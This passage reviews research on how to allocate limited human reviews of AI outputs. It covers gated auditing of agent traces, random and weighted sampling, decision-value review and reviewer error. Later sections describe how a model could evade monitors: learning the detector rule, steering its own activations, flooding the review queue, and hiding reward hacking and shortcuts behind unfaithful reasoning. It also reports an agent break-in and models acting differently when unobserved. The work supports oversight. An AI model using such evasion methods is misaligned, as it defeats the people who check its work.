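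*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) measures how many failures a first stage misses. This stage, a low-compute gate, applies fixed rules to an agent's next action and its earlier steps, and doesn't use explanations. For example, a rule might fire when an agent has read sensitive data and then tries to send something out. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, runs only when a rule fires. It reads the agent's preceding steps and judges the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

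The test used 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark, of which 81 were unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than full auditing and caught 59 unsafe runs instead of 66. Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that gated auditing missed. In five of these, the gate skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the benchmark records only by element number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor saw the relevant actions but judged them too mildly to flag the run.

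Tuning made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues had a language model revise the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed unsafe runs and false alarms. This tuning requires known failures, which a novelty score is supposed to work without. The false alarm rate also varied a lot, and the tuned gate flagged 24.2% of the safe runs in a separate validation set. The researchers also counted a run as flagged when Anthropic's safety filters refused to let the auditor process it, so some detections came from those filters.

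For a team with few human reviewers, false alarms may matter more than missed runs. At the rates in the table, full auditing would flag about 11,800 harmless outputs a day in the running example, and the tuned gate about 5,900. Staff who read 200 randomly chosen flagged outputs a day would find about 0.3 bad ones after full auditing and 0.5 after the gate, although the gate misses more bad outputs overall. But this comparison is based on eight false alarms from full auditing and four from the gate, a difference that could be due to chance.

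### What random reviews are for

If the staff use all 200 reviews on high-scoring outputs, they learn nothing about the outputs that the detector ranks low. If they instead choose 150 outputs by score and draw 50 at random from the other 99,850, each random review represents 1,997 outputs.

The staff learn very little from one day of random reviews. If none of the 50 outputs is bad, they can say with 95% confidence only that the share of bad outputs among the rest is below about 6%, or nearly 6,000 a day. This is because, if 5.8% of outputs were bad, the chance of finding none in 50 reviews would be 0.942⁵⁰, or about 5%. After a year with no bad outputs among 18,250 random reviews, the limit would be about 0.016%, or 16 a day, assuming the model and its work had not changed.

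The staff can combine both kinds of review into one estimate by weighting each bad output they find by the inverse of its selection probability:

estimated number of bad outputs = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the reviewed outputs

Here yᵢ is 1 if output i is bad and 0 if it isn't, and πᵢ is the probability that the procedure selected it. The 150 chosen outputs were certain to be read, so each bad one counts once, while a bad output among the 50 random ones counts 1,997 times.

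Suppose that three of the day's 20 bad outputs are among the 150, and 17 are among the rest. The random reviews find one of the 17 on about 0.85% of days. The estimate is 2,000 on those days and 3 on the others, so it averages 3 + 0.0085 × 1,997, or about 20, the true number. Dividing the three bad outputs by 200 reviews would instead give a rate of 1.5%, or 1,500 bad outputs a day.

An estimate that jumps between 3 and 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 184, is unbiased but nearly useless for a single day. The staff could make it steadier by lowering the selection probability gradually. For example, they could read the top 100 outputs, 50 of the next 5,000, and 50 of the remaining 94,900. If the top 100 contained three bad outputs, the next 5,000 contained 14, and the rest contained three, the standard deviation would fall to about 84.

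Random reviews also protect the audited set. If staff add only the oddities that the detector picked out, rare reasons will gradually become common there, and a detector that treats rare reasons as suspicious will stop flagging them. (A model that could predict which outputs people will read gives another reason for a random share.)

Random reviews are slow to find what a detector misses. If it misses four of the 20 bad outputs each day, 50 random reviews a day will find one of those about once every 16 months. With a detector that catches 80% of bad outputs and flags 1% of good ones, moving those 50 reviews away from flagged outputs lowers the number of bad ones found from 3.1 to about 2.4 a day. The team therefore finds a few hundred fewer bad outputs a year in exchange for an unbiased estimate and a small chance of finding something the detector missed. That can be worthwhile if the company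 will use the estimate to decide whether to keep relying on the detector. A team with a capable AI reviewer might prefer to have it read a much larger random sample and have people check some of its verdicts.

### Adjusting the chances as verdicts come in

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more efficient way to set the selection probabilities. Language models judge every case, and people label a few. The method gives every case a positive chance of human review, and a higher chance where human labels are hard to predict from the models' judgments. It learns which cases these are from the labels already collected, then uses inverse weighting to correct for the uneven selection. This produces a range for the average human label that, unlike an ordinary confidence interval, stays valid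 even if the team checks it every day and stops reviewing once it is narrow enough.

On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the range to a width of 0.10. That is roughly 21% fewer than the best competing method, which needed about 1,100.

The rule behind it spreads reviews more evenly than ranking by suspicion. If an output has probability p of being bad, the best probability of selecting it for review is proportional to the standard deviation of the yes-or-no verdict, √(p(1 − p)). Suppose 10% of the outputs in one group are bad and 0.01% in another. The standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.01, so each output in the first group is 30 times as likely to be reviewed, although it is 1,000 times as likely to be bad. This suits estimating how common bad outputs are, but staff who only want to find as many as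 possible would put every review into the first group.

A similar rule can divide reviews between kinds of task. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) sets each task's share in proportion to √(wA/c), where w is the task's importance, c is the cost of each review, and A is the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions don't explain. If coding tasks have four times the unexplained variation of refund tasks and are otherwise the same, they should get twice as many reviews. If each coding review also costs four times as much, both should get the same number.

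Nobody knows A beforehand, so the method estimates it as the reviews come in. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. In a real survey with 68 questions, it saved at most 4.5%. Both studies estimate averages, for which a modest saving is useful, and neither tests whether adaptive review finds rare misbehaviour.

### Reviews that would change a decision

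A reviewer can have information about a case that the model lacks without changing what anyone does. Suppose letting a bad output through costs a company nine times as much as blocking a good one. The company should then block an output if the probability that it is bad exceeds 10%. The table gives two outputs that the company would let through without a review.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
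| Probability of being bad before review | 2% | 8% |
| Probability if the reviewer objects | 8% | 50% |
| Probability if the reviewer approves | 0.5% | 1% |
| Chance that the reviewer objects | 20% | 14% |
| Average saving from the review | 0 | 0.57 |

An objection to output A quadruples the probability that it is bad, but the company still lets it through, so the review is worth nothing. An objection to output B leads the company to block it. Letting it through would cost 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 on average and blocking it costs 0.5, so the objection saves 4. Reviewers object to B about one time in seven, so the review is worth 0.57.

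Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call this average saving "boundary regret" and prove that it equals the value of consulting the reviewer. They tested it on 500 chest X-rays, using an image classifier and five radiologists who each looked for five conditions. For each radiologist, the majority verdict of the other four counted as the truth. They estimated a radiologist's likely response to each X-ray and ranked the X-rays by the value of that response.

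The table shows the gain in correct decisions, in percentage points, when both kinds of mistake count equally. "Expected information" ranks cases by how much the radiologist is expected to improve the prediction, whether or not that changes the decision.

| Share reviewed | Boundary regret | Uncertainty (entropy or margin) | Expected information | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
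| 10% | 8.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 16.4 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 20.2 |

Boundary regret beat uncertainty at every budget. Expected information did only slightly better than random choice at the 5% budget, even though it used the same estimates of the radiologists' responses.

The advantage depended on how correct decisions were rewarded. When correctly detecting a condition was rewarded five times as much as correctly ruling one out, boundary regret performed about as well as a rule that picks cases nearest to the point where the best decision changes. Shah and colleagues then reversed the rewards, so that a positive decision was worthwhile only above a probability of 5/6. The classifier rarely gave probabilities near that point, and no rule gained much at any budget. With the rewards reversed, 97.4% of the tenth of cases where the model and the radiologist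 disagreed most had no estimated decision value, compared with 11.2% under equal rewards, although the radiologists' knowledge was the same.

Reviews helped much more often with these X-rays than they do in the running example. Randomly reviewing 5% of cases raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a net gain of more than one correct outcome for every three reviews. The method also requires predicting reviewers' responses well, which is hard for a kind of failure that nobody has seen. If a company underestimates the harm from a failure, the calculation will assign fewer reviews to it.

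Reviewing one of an AI model's outputs can also affect others. A single refund approval may be too small to matter, but discovering that the model accepts authorization from made-up supervisors could lead the company to retrain it. Finding the first bad output of a new kind is therefore more useful than finding the twentieth, which is another reason to spread reviews across groups.

### Whether reviewers judge the cases correctly

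All these calculations assume that reviewers are always right, but reviewers miss bad outputs and object to good ones. Suppose three of the day's 200 outputs are bad, and reviewers recognise 70% of bad outputs and wrongly object to 5% of good ones (these error rates are invented). They will object to about 12 outputs, of which about two are bad. If a second person judges those 12 independently and just as accurately, and the staff keep only the cases to which both object, about two remain, of which 1.5 are bad on average. The second reading adds only about 12 reviews, but it loses some of the bad outputs that the first reviewer recognised.

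The closest evidence on real error rates comes from an easier task. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, 36 people judged whether a person in census data earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant judged 40 cases that a model was most uncertain about, 20 chosen by an early version of the model and 20 by a better-trained one. A third of the participants saw only the case, a third also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a chart of attributions.

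| Cases chosen by | Case only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 66.7% correct | 62.1% correct | 63.3% correct |
| Better-trained model | 54.2% correct | 58.8% correct | 55.0% correct |

The better model picked harder cases, and people's accuracy on them was not far above chance. One of the researchers, who knew the task very well, got 75% right on cases from the early model. So a selection rule can fill a queue with cases that its reviewers can't judge. Selecting for novelty might do this too, since reviewers have less experience with unfamiliar reasons, but the study tested only uncertainty.

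Explanations made little difference on average because they helped some people and misled others. Participants who had done well during practice judged more accurately with the attributions than with the prediction alone. Those who had done badly became less accurate and were more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. With only 12 people in each condition, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using explanations in novel cases, where even a good reviewer may be inexperienced.

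Participants did give lower ratings to the explanations of wrong predictions, so the attributions held some useful information. A team could ask reviewers for a verdict before showing them the explanation, to try to get this benefit without the pull towards agreement. This would help less when the explanation is fluent text, such as the descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders, because a false but convincing description may lead a reviewer to change a correct verdict.

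Some cases are also too long for anyone to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. METR's investigators used AI for much of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and were unsure how far they could trust the results. A budget of 200 reviews a day makes sense only for short outputs or selected passages.

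### What laboratories disclose about their choices

In October 2026, OpenAI described a longer version of two-stage screening, with four automated layers that begin with probes on activations. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. These audits could serve the same purpose as random reviews if they include work the monitors didn't flag.

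*Misalignment monitoring*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, describes a monitor for agents that customers build. The monitor checks whether an agent is following the user's instructions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. It can stop a conversation, but a flag means only that the agent's actions need review. Focusing on these high-stakes actions is close to the idea of spending reviews where they could change a decision, although OpenAI doesn't describe it in those terms.

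There are few figures on how much reaches human reviewers. According to LLMBase, a website about AI models, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, which required human review. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every conversation that employees had reported through formal channels. This is a modest test because employees report only what they notice, so it would not reveal failures that both they and the monitor missed.

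## Models that could anticipate the selection

The running example treats the model's bad outputs as fixed, whatever the company chooses to read. People who face audits, however, adapt to them. An employee who pads expense claims may notice that auditors check every claim above £500 and start filing claims for £490. A capable model could in principle adapt to a review rule in a similar way. Training could also shape a model to fit the rule even if the model knew nothing about it.

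### What a model would need

When staff select behaviours for review by how novel their explanations are, a model could deliberately avoid review only if it knew this rule, had some idea of what people had audited, and had some influence over its own internal states.

Knowledge of the rule is probably the easiest to acquire, because companies and researchers publish descriptions of their detectors and models learn from public text. ARC suggests a hard test for this situation, in which a defender must commit to a detection method before an attacker plants a backdoor in the model. ARC would count reliable wins by defenders as meaningful evidence that researchers can tell apart mechanisms within a model. Most tests of novelty detectors are easier, because the experimenters plant the abnormal behaviour without trying to beat a particular detector.

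Even if a company keeps its audited set private, a model might predict much of it, because the set consists of the model's own ordinary work. The refund model, for example, could infer without seeing a list that people have mostly seen approvals based on receipts.

The hardest requirement for a model is influencing its own internal states, and this difficulty is the main advantage of selecting by reasons. The employee only has to change the claim, whereas the refund model would have to approve a fraudulent request using computations that resemble those behind a normal approval. This is not impossible. Keenan and colleagues note that models and inputs optimised against detectors that read activations have evaded them. Research on introspection examines how much influence models have over their internal states without such optimisation.

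### Models' influence over their own activations

In one experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence matched a vector representing the word. In every model, the match was stronger when the prompt asked the model to think about the word, though most models still showed some trace of the word when told not to think about it. In Claude Opus 4.1, promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Prompts that only mentioned the word had a weaker effect or none.

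Lindsey also tested whether models can detect their own internal states. When he inserted the activation pattern for a concept into Opus 4 or 4.1, at a suitable layer and strength, the model detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. He calls the ability highly unreliable. But a model may not need this ability to change its activations on request, since he thinks the two abilities probably rely on very different mechanisms.

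In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) turned the copying experiment into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. The benchmark combines six measures into a score from 0 (no control) to 1 (perfect control), and the models scored between 0.059 and 0.538. Nearly all could strengthen a concept on request and adjust its strength in steps, but none could confine the change to a chosen layer.

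The ability doesn't consistently increase with a model's general capability. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored highest, and in most families the newer models tended to score lower. But the score did rise during the training of two Olmo models, from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training was designed to improve it. When Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials while thinking about a given concept, the effect weakened only slightly as the problems became harder, even though accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. The concepts were simple ones such as bread, so these results are weak evidence about a model's control over something like an intention to deceive.

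To avoid a detector, a model would also have to change a score, possibly without information about what the score measures. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing models a score computed from their activations after every sentence and asking them to raise or lower it. On the paper's scale, 98% of reference sentences score within a 100-point range. When the models could write their own sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its score by 24 points over 20 turns and Qwen3.5 27B by 11.

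The researchers then had one model write the sentences and scored another model's activations on them. The same two writers moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so they had learned, at least in part, which sentences raise or lower the score. A model can learn this without access to its own activations.

To isolate direct influence, Baldelli and colleagues fixed the sentence, so that only the model's processing of it could change. They measured the effect of real feedback compared with random scores, then subtracted the effect under the instruction to lower the score from the effect under the instruction to raise it. For example, if real feedback raised the score by 2 points under the instruction to raise it and by 0.2 under the instruction to lower it, the difference would be 1.8. After 30 turns, Qwen3.5 27B had the largest difference of the ten models, at 1.8. The difference was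 1.1 for Qwen3.6 27B, 0.4 for Gemma 4 31B, and within 0.2 of zero for the other seven.

They repeated the test on eight models with monitors for six properties, including deceptiveness, using sentences that the monitors flagged. On average across the monitors, no model lowered the score as instructed. Qwen3.5 27B had a difference of about one point, but it came from raising the score. Letting the models reason first had no lasting effect, and telling them what the monitor measured made their results worse.

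A shift of one or two points would rarely take an output out of the top 200 unless it was already near the cut-off. Choosing what to write had roughly ten times the effect, but the models received their scores after every sentence, and a company can withhold that feedback. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers don't rule out that larger ones could have more control.

### Three pressures on the review queue

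Ordinary training can favour bad behaviour that resembles audited cases, even if the model does not plan it. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that agents discovered more complex and harder-to-detect shortcuts as the company scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). One likely reason is that developers remove the shortcuts they notice, so the ones that keep earning rewards look like normal work.

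Novel but harmless outputs can also fill the review queue. If the number of flags rises from 1,000 to 10,000 a day, staff who read a random 200 each day cover 2% of them instead of 20%. If 16 of each day's flagged outputs are bad, staff would find about one every three days instead of about three a day.

A model could deliberately increase the number of flags, but a new product or many new customers writing in another language could also have this effect. The increase is easy to see, and staff can group similar flags before reading any. It doesn't affect reviews drawn at random from all outputs. If staff pick 50 of 100,000 outputs at random, each has a 0.05% chance of being reviewed that way, however many the detector flags.

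The slowest pressure is a gradual change in what counts as normal. Suppose a detector flags any output more than 2 units from its nearest audited case. The staff clear a harmless output at a distance of 2.1 and add it to the audited set. The next one lies 2.1 units beyond that, and they clear it too. After ten such steps, an output 21 units from the nearest original case counts as normal, even though each decision was reasonable. Clearing a bad output by mistake moves the boundary in the same way.

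Scores can also drift while the output stays the same. In the tests with fixed sentences, Baldelli and colleagues found that the monitors' scores moved by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. That is far more than any model shifted them by following instructions. A fall in scores during a long conversation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is hiding something. If a team's audited set contains only short conversations, the scores for long ones may be misleading.

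### What it takes to deter a violation

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the mathematical theory of conflicts in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is keeping to the rules, and that party may gain by breaking them unnoticed. The theory has applications in arms control and auditing.

In a simple version, obeying the rules is worth 0, an unseen violation gains g, and a violation that someone reviews costs L. If the probability of review is p, the average value of a violation is

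(1 − p)g − pL

This is negative, so obeying is better, when p > g/(g + L). The company can raise either the chance of review or L, the loss from being found out. The table shows how large L must be for different ways of choosing reviews. The first two rows apply only to violations that the detector flags.

| Reviews | Chance of review | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 among 1,000 flagged outputs | 20% | 4g |
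| 200 among 10,000 flagged outputs | 2% | 49g |
| 50 at random among 1,000 high-stakes outputs | 5% | 19g |
| 50 at random among 100,000 outputs | 0.05% | 1,999g |

If a violation looks familiar to the detector, only the random reviews can catch it, and L must be about 2,000 times g. On average, 1,999 violations would go unseen before the first review, so the penalty has to outweigh the gain from all of them. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the violations they read, L must be about 2,860 times g.

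The survey also explains that an inspector can benefit from announcing a random rule and credibly committing to it, because the other party can then see that a violation isn't worth the risk. The company could therefore publish the rate of random review and keep only the individual draws secret. But announcing a rate of 0.05% might reassure a potential violator unless the penalty is enormous.

It is unclear whether a model would respond to such penalties at all. A company that breaks an arms-control or tax rule can lose money, but it is hard to say what a model loses when someone reads its output and retrains it. There is some evidence that oversight and rewards matter. Baldelli and colleagues cite studies in which frontier models behaved differently when they believed nobody was observing them, and Lindsey found that promising a reward changed a model's activations. Neither finding shows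 that a model would behave better if the chance of review rose from 0.05% to 5%.

The inequality can matter even if a model never weighs gains against penalties. Suppose the company uses reviewers' verdicts in training, so that an unreviewed violation earns a reward of g and a reviewed one receives a penalty of L. The average reward for a violation is then the same expression, (1 − p)g − pL. If p is below the threshold, training will tend to make violations more likely, whether or not the model knows its work is reviewed.

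### Why the score shouldn't become a training target

A company might also train the model to have low novelty scores. This would reward the model equally for acting on normal reasons and for acting on bad reasons that the detector doesn't recognise as new.

Google has reported a similar problem with written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

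If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it took without mentioning them would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

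Other training pressures can make a model's written reasoning stop matching its behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an experiment with a KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage a model from moving far from its earlier outputs. With the penalty, models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. A team that compares written reasoning with other explanations therefore can't assume the reasoning is reliable just because nobody trained the model to hide anything.

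None of these experiments used a novelty score as the target, so it is unknown how quickly such a score would stop being useful. Kowalski and colleagues advise developers not to train models against activation monitors, because this could hide a model's control over its activations without removing it.

A company will still want to retrain its model on bad outputs that people have confirmed. This is safer than training on the score, because a person has judged each case, but the score still determines which cases people see. Suppose the detector flags 16 of the 20 bad outputs each day, and retraining eliminates every kind of failure among those 16 but leaves the other four. Staff who read only flagged outputs would find nothing wrong and might conclude that they had fixed the model. Choosing between several versions of a model by their number of flags also favours models whose failures the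 detector misses, though less strongly.

### How well the defences hold up

One defence is to combine signals that fail independently. Suppose two detectors each flag 80% of bad outputs and 1% of good ones, and their errors are unrelated. Together they miss only 4% of bad outputs. About 23 outputs a day are flagged by both, and about 13 of those are bad. If the staff read all 23 and spend their other 177 reviews on outputs that only one detector flagged, they find about 13.4 bad outputs a day, compared with 3.1 using a single detector.

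Real detectors would do worse because they share many errors. Different distance scores on the same activations mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, and an unfamiliar language might set off several detectors at once. If all the errors coincided, the second detector would add nothing. It is better to combine an activation score with a detector that uses different information, such as Keenan and colleagues' loss-based detector, which also caught a backdoor that its trainers had hidden from activation detectors.

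Giving priority to outputs on both lists also creates a weakness. A bad output that avoids just one detector drops from a group the staff read in full to one where they read about 9%. A team that expects a model to adapt should reserve some reviews for the top of each list.

Random selection is harder to anticipate if the staff draw the sample after the model has finished its work, because nothing the model reads while working can then reveal which outputs people will check. The low review rate is a serious limitation, but the staff can raise it for high-stakes outputs, such as those that move money or delete data. A higher rate lowers the penalty needed to deter violations. A model can't avoid the high-stakes group by changing its activations, because membership depends on what the output does. The staff would still need to keep some random reviews for other outputs, or violations there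 would get none.

A fixed core of audited cases protects against gradual change. The company would freeze its original cases as the core and measure each new output against both the core and the growing audited set. The output that lay 21 units from every original case would look ordinary against the audited set but extreme against the core. But much of the company's legitimate work may change within a year, and using the core for the daily queue would flag all the changed work. The staff could instead use the core to check the audited set, by periodically rereading the additions farthest from the core.

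The core must consist of cases, not stored activations, because a new version of the model will represent the same request differently. After each update, staff would have to rerun the core cases and check that the new outputs are still good. They can also keep a fixed collection of confirmed bad outputs. Keenan and colleagues suggest that their method can treat an output as more suspicious if its losses rise and fall with those of known anomalies. This signal doesn't weaken as the audited set grows, but it helps only with failures that resemble ones people have already found.

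A detector's score can influence training even if developers leave it out of the training objective, because they may adjust the training data or choose a different version of the model after seeing what the detector flags. A company could guard against this by keeping a second detector in reserve, using it only for occasional checks and never to choose training cases. If retraining sharply cuts the number of flags from the detector in daily use but not from the reserve detector, the model may have adapted to the first detector without improving. The reserve detector would lose its independence if developers began retraining the model in response to its results.
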